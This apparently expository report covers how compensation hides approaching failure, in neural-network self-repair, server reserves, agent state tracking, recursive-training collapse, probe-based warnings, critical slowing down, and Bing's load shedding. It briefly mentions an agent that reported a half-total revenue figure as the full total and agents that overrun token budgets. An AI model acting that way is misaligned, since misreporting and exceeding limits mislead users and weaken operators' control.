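McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a 7-billion-weight model as it recalled facts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which process each token position separately, normally lower the leading token's score, and they lowered it less after the removal. The model was trained without dropout, so this kind of compensation can arise even when parts of the network are never disabled during training.

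Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

They attributed perhaps 30% of the effect to normalisation, a step that divides the running total by its overall size $S$. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. For a head in the last layer, if $\ell$ is the correct token's original score and $d$ is the head's direct contribution, the score changes by approximately

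$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell-\frac{S}{S'}\,d,$$

where $S'$ is the size after removal. With a score of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and a total that shrinks by 2%, the change is $0.3-0.51$, or about −0.2. In this example, normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda also identified neurons that oppose a head's output and weaken when it is gone, and concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

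### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that much of this apparent repair comes from activity already present before the damage. On their account, some later parts of the network constantly counteract an earlier signal. When that signal disappears, so does the opposition, and the output recovers as if those parts had begun to compensate for the loss.

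Removing a part can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on after a loss, because it compares only two conditions, with the part and without it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They gave four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, pairs of statements that differed in one detail, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and asked whether each was true. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

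They then set the core neurons to values between their readings on the two statements. The dose is +1 when the normal signal is intact, 0 at the midpoint, where it no longer favours either answer, and −1 when the signal is the one from the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later part to the correct verdict followed approximately

$$E=\text{own}+g\times\text{dose}.$$

Here "own" is what the part contributes at dose 0, and $g$ is how strongly it responds to the core signal. A part with a negative $g$ is a counterweight. For example, if own is 1 and $g$ is −3, the part contributes −2 in the normal model, +1 when the signal is gone and +4 when the signal is reversed. The part appears to switch from hindering the model to helping it, but it follows the same rule throughout. A part with a positive $g$ is a relay, which passes the signal on and weakens along with it.

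Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts and count the 68 with a slope reliably different from zero as following the law. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 also predicted the results at −½ and +½, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. This is better evidence of a straight-line relationship than a nonzero slope, which doesn't prove one. Many other smooth curves would also pass through those in-between points, but a backup that stayed idle until the signal fell below some level would fit poorly.

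The dose scale may also explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Researchers often remove a neuron by setting it to zero. Suppose a core neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so zero is a dose of −3 for the true statement, which strongly reverses the signal, and +3 for the false one, which strengthens it. Researchers who think they removed the neuron in the same way on every text may have applied very different doses.

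The evidence is still narrow. It comes from one true-or-false task, scored on a single token, in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, plus a check on GPT-2 Small. In that check, seven of the ten heads in reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The theory fits the late MLP layers in McGrath and colleagues' experiment well, because those layers were already opposing the leading token. It is still unclear whether the theory also explains the growth of layer 20. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation here, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the tasks and methods differed.

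The law also holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and the response levels off beyond full reversal. A bit flip that multiplies a core neuron's output by 65,536 is far outside that range, so counterweights cannot be relied on to protect against it.

A network's output can survive the removal of an important part because later parts may compensate for the loss or stop counteracting the removed part. Suppose a part adds 3 points to the right answer's score and later parts respond by subtracting 2. Removing the part also ends that subtraction, so the score falls by only 1 point, a third of what the part contributed. Testing parts one at a time can also hide their importance. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, silencing individual critical neurons had almost no effect, but silencing the whole set wrecked the model. An engineer who trims a network by removing every part that seems unimportant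 when tested alone could therefore remove all the critical neurons.

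## Why steady behaviour can hide a coming collapse

When one part of a system compensates for damage elsewhere, as in self-repair, the output shows only the damage that the compensation didn't absorb. Performance can stay constant while the system uses up its capacity to compensate, so good performance at one level of stress doesn't show how much more the system could take.

### Equal output, unequal reserves

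Suppose a service runs on ten servers, any four of which can handle all the work. Whenever a server fails, the others take over its share. Output stays at 100% through six losses, but the seventh leaves only three servers and the service stops.

If $n$ servers are working and the service needs $k$, its reserve is $n-k$. Output stays at 100% as long as the reserve is zero or more, so someone who sees only the output can't tell a reserve of six from a reserve of zero, even though failure is far more likely at zero. The table assumes that each server has a 1% chance of failing each day, independently of the others, and that nobody repairs failed servers.

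| Servers working | Reserve | Output | Chance that the service stops within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 100% | 1 in 860 billion |
| 8 | 4 | 100% | 1 in 180 million |
| 6 | 2 | 100% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 1 in 25 |

The daily risk grows by a factor of more than 30 billion before the output changes at all.

Suppose another service also needs four servers but starts with only five. Both services still run at 100% after losing one server, so a test that removes at most one can't distinguish them. After that loss, the larger service can lose five more servers and still run at 100%, but the smaller one can't lose any. Two systems that behave the same up to a given stress can therefore be at different distances from failure.

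This doesn't mean steady systems are usually in danger. A service that runs at 100% may well have all ten servers working. A test that stops short of failure is also useful, because full output after losing three servers shows that it takes more than three losses to make the service fail.

Other aspects of behaviour sometimes reveal a shrinking reserve. In a busy queue, for example, response times rise well before many requests start to miss their deadlines. An agent might also complete as many tasks as before but need more retries for each one, and a tester who records only the completion rate would not see the extra retries.

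### Saturation and decompensation

Woods calls a system saturated when responding to current demands has used up its capacity to respond. The risk of saturation depends on how much capacity remains relative to what current and upcoming demands will require. Two spare servers may be enough if replacements arrive tomorrow, but not if a heatwave is about to knock out three.

Woods redefines brittleness as having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation, so a system can be brittle even while it performs perfectly.

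Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. At first, the system compensates for a growing disturbance and performance looks normal. Once the compensation reaches its limit, performance collapses. The speed of the disturbance matters as much as its size. If servers fail faster than technicians can repair them, the reserve of working servers shrinks every day.

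Woods (2019) also proposes a "Law of Fluency", that well-adapted work looks so easy that it hides how difficult its demands are. If so, observers are least likely to ask how much reserve a system has left when it is compensating best.

Decompensation is also a medical term, and doctors face the same problem with bleeding patients. As *Real-Time Comparison of Machine Learning-Enabled Devices for Measuring Compensatory Reserve Status* explains, the body's compensation can mask blood loss, which makes the usual vital signs unreliable. Researchers at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research therefore developed a measure of the reserve itself. *An Explainable Machine-Learning Model for Compensatory Reserve Measurement* defines it as

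$$\text{CRM}=1-\frac{\text{BLV}}{\text{BLV}_{\text{HDD}}},$$

where BLV is the volume of blood a patient has lost and BLV$_{\text{HDD}}$ is the loss at which that patient's circulation would decompensate. Suppose two patients have each lost 0.9 litres. If one would collapse at 1.2 litres and the other at 1.8, their reserves are 25% and 50%.

Nobody can know either volume with certainty in an emergency, so the researchers trained algorithms to estimate the reserve from the shape of the pulse wave in the arteries. The training required recordings of people whose compensation was failing. Bleeding volunteers to that point would have been dangerous and unethical, so the researchers applied suction to the lower body, which draws blood away from the heart and imitates blood loss. According to *Verification and Validation of Lower Body Negative Pressure*, they used data from 201 people and more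 than 650,000 waveform recordings. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the resulting algorithm.

### Why not just test until the system breaks?

A tester can find the reserve from behaviour alone by raising the stress until the system fails. For example, removing the ten servers one by one shows that six were spare. This is a good objection to relying on internal measurements, and it is stronger for software than for patients, because a tester can break a copy of a model and leave the original running.

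But such a test covers only the stresses that the tester can apply. Testing a single Waymo car, for example, would not have revealed the shortage of remote assistants. Different stresses can also use up the same reserve. If traffic doubles, the ten-server service needs eight servers instead of four, so it fails when it loses a third server. A test at normal traffic would have shown it failing only at the seventh loss.

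The result also applies only to the state the system was in when it was tested. It doesn't cover a service that has since lost three servers, or an agent whose context has filled with outdated values. To test a running agent this way, a tester would have to copy its context, memory and pending work, and simulate everything it interacts with.

Internal measurements could fill these gaps, but researchers would first have to show that they track the reserve. Even a count of working servers can mislead. If all ten servers depend on one database, the count suggests a reserve of six, even though a single fault could stop the service. In a neural network, a part that seems to act as a spare when researchers remove another part may instead have been working against that part, and stopped once it was gone.

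A useful internal measure has to change early enough before a failure for someone to act. It also has to stay normal when no failure is coming, or people will learn to ignore it. Checking both requires examples of real failures, as it did for blood loss. Calibrating the measure therefore means testing systems until they fail. It can then help in situations that nobody can safely or cheaply test.

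### The agent that lost track of its world

Song and Cai did more than locate sudden drops in performance. They also asked what fails first, the agent's knowledge of its surroundings or its choice of actions. They used three simulated environments in which a program kept the true state of the world at every step:

- In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order.
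- In GraphNav, it has to reach a target room through doors that may need keys or switches.
- In ToolDAG, it calls a series of tools, many of which need results from earlier calls.

The agent keeps a written record of the world and calls a language model three times per step. One call reads the record and chooses an action. Another updates the record after the action, adding new facts and deleting stale ones. A third checks the action for errors but cannot change it.

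The researchers varied both state size (the number of items the agent had to track) and state dependency (the number of conditions that determined whether an action was allowed). The main experiment combined the four state sizes, from 5 to 40 items, with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Each run had a limit of 40 steps. The researchers mainly tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and used GPT-4o mini for comparison.

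On the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5, less often at size 10 and never at size 20 or above. GPT-4o mini's main drop came later, near size 20. In the navigation task, each extra condition reduced success more in larger worlds. In the tool task, extra conditions lowered success even at size 5.

Success on the puzzle drops too steeply to be explained by a constant risk of failure per item. A perfect score in 100 runs means the true success rate is probably at least 97%. If each item added the same independent risk, success at four times the size would be at least $0.97^4$, or 89%, but it was zero. Either the items interfere with each other or something else gets harder as the puzzle grows. The 40-step limit may partly explain the drop, because larger puzzles may need more moves, and Song and Cai found that the length limit affected success.

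In a finer scan at the lowest dependency, the critical size was 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later, but these figures support that only weakly, since GPT-4o mini reached it later than GPT-4o despite being the smaller and generally weaker version.

To find out what failed first, they compared the agent's record with the true state at each step. They counted the record as failed once its average agreement with the truth over recent steps fell below half. They also noted the first invalid action, such as trying to go through a locked door. They analysed 447 failed runs near the drop, all of which included both events.

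| Environment | Model | Record failed first | Both in the same step | Invalid action first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o mini | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o mini | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o mini | 73% | 25% | 2% |

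The median lead was two steps in all six cases. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the puzzle, average agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 68%, then 51%, then 39% at the action itself. The agent could keep acting validly for a while because a wrong entry does no harm until an action depends on it. For example, if the agent records a key as being in the kitchen when it is in the hall, the error has no effect until an action requires the key.

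The result is good evidence that these agents usually failed because they had the wrong facts, since an agent that planned badly from correct facts would have made invalid actions first. It is weaker evidence for an early warning, because the analysis includes only failed runs. It doesn't show how often the record fell below half in runs that went on to succeed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The warning time also varied a lot between runs. Two steps before the invalid action, the average record was still 63% to 73% correct, depending on environment and model, although the typical record had supposedly already failed.

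The record is also ordinary text written by an agent built for this experiment, so the finding doesn't concern hidden activity inside a network. Many agents keep no such record, and the owners of those that do usually have no complete true state to compare it with, though they could check a few entries at random. The models were small or dated, and newer ones may lose track of the world later or differently. Two steps would be enough time for an automatic check to pause an agent, but rarely enough for a person to step in.

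### Silent collapse in models trained on their own output

A model can also lose diversity while its test scores hold steady or improve. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) studied this in recursive training, where each generation of a model learns partly or wholly from text that the previous generation wrote, and the stress is the number of generations.

Recursive training tends to favour common words and phrases. If a model slightly underuses a rare expression, that expression appears less often in the next model's training data, and the next model uses it even less. Ordinary test scores barely reflect the loss at first, because they depend mostly on common text.

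Zhang tracked diversity by measuring the entropy of the model's predictions on 2,000 fixed prompts. Entropy falls as the predictions concentrate on fewer continuations. Zhang also measured how much the network's internal representations changed between generations. The usual test score was perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

In the main experiment, Zhang trained a small model five times on simple children's stories, raising the share of synthetic text from zero to 100% over the first generations. Zhang counted hidden shrinkage as starting when entropy fell below half its initial value or, in unclear cases, when the change in representations shrank enough. Collapse counted as visible when perplexity rose to more than five times its best value so far and stayed there. Hidden shrinkage started at a median of generation 4, and collapse became visible at a median of generation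 6.

Zhang says the shrinkage came before visible collapse in all five runs, but the published quartiles contradict this. The lower and upper quartiles are generations 4 and 6 for the shrinkage, and both are generation 6 for visible collapse. With five runs, this is possible only if the shrinkage came in the same generation as the collapse, or later, in at least one run.

A run with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, shows the pattern in more detail. The table also includes a run that kept 10% of the training text real.

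| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, unregulated run | 3.48 | 3.07 | 2.64 | 2.12 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Perplexity, unregulated run | 30.9 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 50.1 | 74.7 | 102.5 | 130.0 |
| Entropy, 10% real text | 3.48 | 2.15 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.87 | 1.98 |
| Perplexity, 10% real text | 30.9 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 31.9 |

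The first two generations of the unregulated run are the clearest evidence of silent collapse. Entropy fell by 24% while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0, so anyone who relied on perplexity would have thought training was going well.

However, the length of the warning depends on the thresholds. Entropy fell below half its starting value in generation 4, three generations before perplexity passed five times its minimum. But perplexity had already doubled by generation 4, so if a doubling counts as visible damage, the drop in entropy gave no advance warning. A more sensitive entropy threshold would have been crossed earlier.

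It might also have caused more false alarms, and the original threshold already caused one. In the run with 10% real text, entropy fell below half its starting value in generations 2 and 3, but the model never collapsed. Its entropy recovered to 2.21 by generation 10, and its perplexity ended slightly better than at the start.

Zhang also tested whether models became harder to rescue, which is closer to measuring a reserve. In one of the five runs on children's stories, Zhang briefly trained the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 with 0.5% real text. Their perplexity afterwards was 64, 57, 92 and 124. More training with 10% real text brought all four to between 37 and 41. Rescue first became harder between generations 4 and 6, around the time when visible collapse usually began, so it's unclear whether recoverability falls before the damage shows.

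Entropy is also fairly easy to observe. Anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can compute it, and a tester could estimate diversity from samples of its text. Zhang's results support monitoring other measures besides the standard test score, but they don't show that an operator needs to look inside the network.

### Probes that warn before a loop starts

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could predict that a model would get stuck repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Loops suit this test because they begin at an identifiable token, so researchers can tell whether an alarm came before or after the loop began.

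The researchers used three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked the labels in the test set. The researchers trained the probes to fire starting 256 tokens before a loop, then set each probe's threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm.

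The table shows the probes that read the model's activity without changing the network. The percentages cover only looping responses that triggered an alarm, but the probes flagged nearly all looping responses.

| Model | Loops in the test set | Probe fired before the loop | Random alarm fired before the loop | Median timing of the probe's first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 116 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
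| Llama-3.1-8B | 284 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 315 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes usually gave a warning on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral they mostly fired after the loop had started. A version that needed more compute, because it trained small additions to a copy of the network's layers, raised the share of Mistral's loops flagged in advance to 39% at best, and its median alarm still came 44 tokens too late. Mistral's activity may contain little sign of a loop before it begins.

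The usual way of scoring probes hides this difference. All of these probes scored above 0.99 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates healthy from failed responses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So did a rule that fired only when a response reached the token limit, which can never give a warning. Rules based on repeated text or on the model's confidence detected many loops, but they didn't warn much more often than random alarms did.

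Even a fairly good warning system can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. The Apertus test set contained about 3,650 responses, of which 116 looped. The probe warned in time about 76 of them, but it also fired on 5.6% of healthy responses, or about 200. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Rechecking 200 healthy responses takes little work, but cutting them off could do more harm than the loops.

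The warnings were also less reliable on prompts from sources not used to train the probes. The share of alarms that came before the loop fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. False alarms fell as well, to below 1%, so part of the loss may come from thresholds that were too strict for the new prompts.

De Negri and colleagues found that the probes flagged more of a healthy response the longer it ran. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began later than healthy responses ended, so a probe could do fairly well by partly tracking length. An internal measure therefore needs its own validation, because a probe can predict failures in one dataset without measuring how close the model is to failing.

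The models in the experiment also answered ordinary prompts, with no stepwise increase in stress, and some responses went wrong. The results show that, in at least some models, internal activity can contain signs of a failure before the text does. They don't show that a probe can measure how much more noise, damage or load a model could withstand.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have long looked for warnings that need no detailed knowledge of a system's inner workings. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain tipping points. A simple model shows why this would be visible in advance. Let $x_t$ be a system's distance from its normal state at time $t$, and suppose that

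$$x_{t+1}=\lambda x_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The system's own variance is then $\sigma^2/(1-\lambda^2)$. The correlation between one step and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is simply $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ |
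|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

At $\lambda=1$, disturbances stop dying out and the normal state is no longer stable. Rising variance and autocorrelation might therefore indicate that the system is approaching a tipping point, even though its average state has hardly changed.

Queues behave in a similar way. A server that can complete ten requests a second clears a backlog of 100 in about 20 seconds if five new requests arrive each second. At nine new requests a second it takes 100 seconds, and at 9.9 it takes 1,000. An operator could measure this recovery time after small bursts of traffic, long before the server is overloaded.

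The ten-server service gives no such warning. Its output doesn't fluctuate, so there is no recovery time to measure, and losing the sixth server looks the same as losing the first. The remaining servers do get busier, but that shows only if someone measures their load.

Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, list ecological cases on both sides. Experiments with yeast, with algae-like bacteria and with a whole lake found the expected signals before a sudden change. In these cases, the researchers had good reason to expect a tipping point of the right kind, and they had good data or an undisturbed comparison. Other collapses come without slowing down:

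- In a model of a food chain with three species, a small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, with no earlier change in the variance of any population.
- In a model of a chaotic prey population, variance fell as the population approached extinction.
- A large enough shock can push any system out of its normal state, however quickly it recovers from small ones.

Slowing down can also occur without a collapse. In another model, a prey population declined smoothly as predation increased, with no tipping point, but its variance and autocorrelation still rose. The signal can also depend on which population is measured. In a model with young fish, adults and predators, it appeared only among the young, and only when the disturbances affected them alone.

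*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes a mechanism that reverses the signal. The system is like a ball in a valley, with small disturbances pushing it up the sides. If the valley becomes narrower and steeper, the ball returns to the bottom faster, so variance and autocorrelation fall, but a smaller push can send it over the edge. Someone who doesn't know which mechanism is at work therefore can't tell from falling variance alone whether a system has become more stable or is about to switch.

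### Does self-training give a warning?

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that models trained on their own output are among the systems that collapse without slowing down. In their model, $P_t(s)$ is the probability that generation $t$ gives to option $s$ out of $N$ options. The next generation's probabilities are

$$P_{t+1}(s)=(1-\beta)\frac{P_t(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{r}P_t(r)^{\alpha}}+\frac{\beta}{N}.$$

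When the feedback strength $\alpha$ is above 1, common options become even more common. The share of fresh variety from outside is $\beta$. If all options start about equally likely, diversity survives as long as $\alpha$ stays below $1/(1-\beta)$. With 50 options and $\beta=0.003$, entropy drops from 3.91 to 1.18 at that threshold, with no stable state in between. Truong and Truong say that variance and autocorrelation stay finite up to the threshold and therefore provide no early warning.

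Their own proof suggests otherwise. It shows that a small disturbance to the diverse state is multiplied by $(1-\beta)\alpha$ in each generation. This factor plays the same role as $\lambda$ above and reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. A disturbance takes 6.6 generations to halve at 90% of the threshold and 69 at 99%, which is critical slowing down. A sudden jump in the final state therefore doesn't rule out a gradual slowing of recovery before it.

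Their practical conclusion could still be right. In their experiments with a small neural network, the diverse and the collapsed states were both stable from 97% of the threshold upwards, so a large disturbance could cause a collapse before recovery became extremely slow. At 97%, a disturbance takes about 23 generations to halve. Zhang's GPT-2 runs lasted only ten generations, too few to measure such a slow recovery.

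The model is compatible with Zhang's finding that diversity declines gradually. Truong and Truong compare where runs end up at different feedback strengths, while Zhang follows runs over time. In this model, sampling text at a temperature of $T$ corresponds to a feedback strength of $1/T$. Zhang used a temperature of 0.7, which gives a feedback strength of 1.43, well above the threshold for training on entirely synthetic text. A run that starts beyond the threshold can lose its diversity over several generations, even if the final outcome changes abruptly at the threshold.

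### From a real signal to a useful one

A signal can exist in theory but have little practical use. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues asked separately whether a system should show slowing down at all, whether realistic measurements can detect it, and whether detecting it helps predict a collapse. They applied these questions to honey bee colonies.

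In one study's models of bee colonies, a colony shrinks as more of its foragers die, and at a critical death rate it can no longer survive. As the death rate approaches that point, the colony should recover more slowly from disturbances. But in simulations with realistic randomness, detecting this slowdown reliably required longer records and more frequent measurements than beekeepers usually have. The study's idealised records covered 10,000 simulated days, more than 27 years.

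Temperature records from real hives showed trends that resembled slowing down, but these did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. Random influences on temperature were more complicated than the theory assumes, and a hive's temperature is an imperfect guide to the strength of its colony. A fall in average temperature distinguished the two groups slightly better than variance and autocorrelation did, but it was also only a modest predictor. Anyone who proposes a subtle warning signal for an AI system should therefore compare it with obvious ones, such as rising response times, more retries or a slow drop in the average score.

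## Building systems that fail gradually or stop safely

An operator who learns that a system is close to failing can do little unless its designers prepared for it. Designers can add spare capacity so that the system fails at a higher level of stress, or let it give coarser or partial answers so that performance declines more gradually. They can also have the system abstain, hand over to a person or stop with a clear error. This may not improve performance at all, but it alerts people to a failure they would otherwise miss.

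### Spare capacity and cheaper answers

The simplest reserve is idle hardware, which costs money even when nothing goes wrong. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) studied a cheaper reserve for driverless cars, where nobody can take over when a computer fails. If one computer fails, the others start backup copies of its critical programs and shut down non-critical ones to make room. In simulations with a balanced mix of programs, this cut the overhead of redundancy by 80% compared with running duplicates all the time. Critical programs stayed as reliable as with full duplication, but non-critical ones became less reliable because a fault elsewhere in the car could now shut them down.

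A service can also do less work for each request. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* gives the example of Google Search, which searches a smaller part of its index when overloaded.

Suppose a service can produce 100 full answers a minute, or 200 coarse ones that are each worth 70% as much to the user. The table compares the average value per request when the service gives only full answers and refuses the requests it can't handle, and when it switches to coarse answers before refusing anyone.

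| Requests per minute | 100 | 125 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Coarse answers first | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Anytime algorithms apply the same idea to a single task. They produce a usable answer early and keep improving it, so the user gets something whenever time runs out. An agent can do this by saving a rough result first and replacing it later. Of the runs where Sonthalia and colleagues' agents hit their token limit, eight ended with no output file. Saving a rough version early would have left the user with something.

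However, a system needs to label partial results as partial. The $32,000 revenue figure was the correct total for half of the rows, and it was harmful only because the agent presented it as the total for all of them.

### How Bing reduces its service under load

Load shedding means dropping some work so that the rest can succeed. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used since 2025. The system mostly drops some of the work within each search instead of refusing searches.

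Before HiLO, each of Bing's services protected itself. In one incident, a new feature increased calls to a shared model, and a spike of less than ten minutes then pushed one data centre past its limit. The model's service reduced its work and stayed available, but other services kept calling it. Bing's relevance score fell by 1.11 points. Stability, the share of repeated identical searches that return identical results, fell from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

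With HiLO, every participating service reports a load factor, a single number for how close it is to overload. Each service bases this number on its own bottleneck, such as processor use or queue length. Every two minutes, HiLO combines the reports and selects one of six product states, from L0 (full service) to L5. The state determines what every participating service does, so callers make fewer requests while the overloaded service simplifies its work. The table shows the effect on a service that reorders search results.

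| State | Processor use saved | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5% | under 0.1 points |
| L2 | 10% | under 0.1 points |
| L3 | 23% | under 0.1 points |
| L4 | 33% | 0.1 to 0.25 points |
| L5 | 36% | 0.1 to 0.25 points |

Like Herlihy and Wing's relaxation lattice, this scheme specifies each step down in advance, but it limits the number of combinations. A dozen services with three levels each could combine in 531,441 ways, but Bing's engineers test and use only six. If HiLO itself fails, each service goes back to its own rules.

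In January 2026, HiLO handled nine traffic surges of 1.02 to 2.38 times the normal peak. Availability stayed above 99.95%, and the largest loss of relevance was 0.425 points, within Bing's limit of 0.5. Availability had also been above 99.95% before HiLO, so the improvement is in quality and stability.

The size of that improvement is uncertain. A later overload lowered relevance by only 0.14 points, compared with 1.11 in the earlier incident, but the two events were not identical. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a set of planned tests at about twice the normal peak traffic. In two data centres, relevance fell by 0.05 and 0.02 points without HiLO and not at all with it. More searches also returned no results without HiLO. But these tests raised traffic slowly, which is easier to handle than a real surge.

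Users notice some of the degradation. In state L1, a measure of result freshness fell by about 11%, and people on mobile devices reworded their searches 3.5% more often. Preparing the states is also slow. One service had more than 90,000 small workflows and took three months to analyze.

HiLO also made some problems easier to overlook. A shortage of model capacity once forced several data centres into reduced service every day for over two weeks, but the problem looked less serious than it was because relevance and error rates stayed within their limits. Bing's engineers now track how often, how deeply and for how long the system degrades, which directly measures how much it is compensating.

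### Retries, fallbacks and circuit breakers

An agent usually can't change how an overloaded model or tool sheds load, but it can avoid making the overload worse. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, ran a language model on one graphics chip and sent it requests at 60% of its capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on a request after 120 seconds. Without retries, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. When clients could retry three times, no request that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge was answered, because four attempts per request raised the load from 60% of capacity to 240%.

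Cancelling abandoned requests did not restore service. Across three models, only 13% to 38% of the requests that followed the surge got an answer. A retry typically waited in the queue for almost two minutes and started less than half a second before its deadline, so most of the model's work was discarded.

Two other policies did restore service. One is a retry budget, which rejects retries once they exceed 10% of new requests. The other has software in front of the model attach a retry to the original request if the model is still processing it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

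| Policy | Recovery within 12 minutes | Requests from the surge that got an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited use of the three retries | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Attaching retries to running work | Yes | 100%, nearly half after more than two minutes |

Attaching retries to the original request suits an agent that needs every answer to finish its task. It works only if that request is still running, so it was useless when requests were cancelled immediately. The experiment used artificial prompts and one type of chip. After a smaller surge of 1.5 times capacity, service recovered even with ordinary retries.

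A circuit breaker sits between a client and a service and counts failed calls. Once too many fail, it stops passing calls on and immediately returns an error for each one. After a pause, it lets a trial call through and resumes normal service if that call succeeds.

*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) simulated requests that pass through five services in a row. When three of the services failed often, 55.4% of requests succeeded without retries and 41.5% with them. Adding a circuit breaker brought success back to within about a percentage point of the level without retries, so it undid the harm from retrying but didn't rescue requests that would have failed anyway. The cause of the harm is less clear, because retries raised the load by only 34%, from half of each service's capacity to about two-thirds, which should not have overloaded the services.

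A circuit breaker could have helped the agent that kept requesting car prices. After a few refusals, the surrounding software could have disabled the tools and told the model that access was denied, leaving it enough turns to explain this to the user. But a breaker that counts errors can't detect a tool that returns plausible but wrong values.

A fallback is a second way to get the work done, such as another model provider. It can fail under the load it takes over. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 requests that switch at once to a backup provider with a limit of, for example, 15 requests a minute. If the rejected clients all retry at the same fixed interval, they keep hitting the limit together. Waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay would spread out the retries, but the last of the 100 requests would still wait almost seven minutes. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in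 distributed systems* warns that fallbacks can cause more problems than they fix, and that the harm from a bad one can take years to appear.

Agents have a further problem with retries, because a failed attempt stays in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this mathematically and concludes that clearing the context before a retry reduces the number of attempts needed. But an agent that forgets the attempt completely may repeat it, so it is probably worth keeping a short note about what failed.

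Agents also need rules for when to stop trying. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets separate limits on retries, new plans, substitute tools, model switches, time and cost. These limits determine when the agent should deliver a reduced result, ask for help or stop. Software outside the model has to enforce them, since agents often overspend even when told their budget. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of such overruns in deployed agents.

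### Abstaining and handing over

A system should abstain when a wrong answer would probably cost more than a right one would gain. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, no answer 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the chance of being right is $q$, answering is worth

$$q-c(1-q),$$

which is positive only if $q>c/(1+c)$. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad, it should be more than 90% sure.

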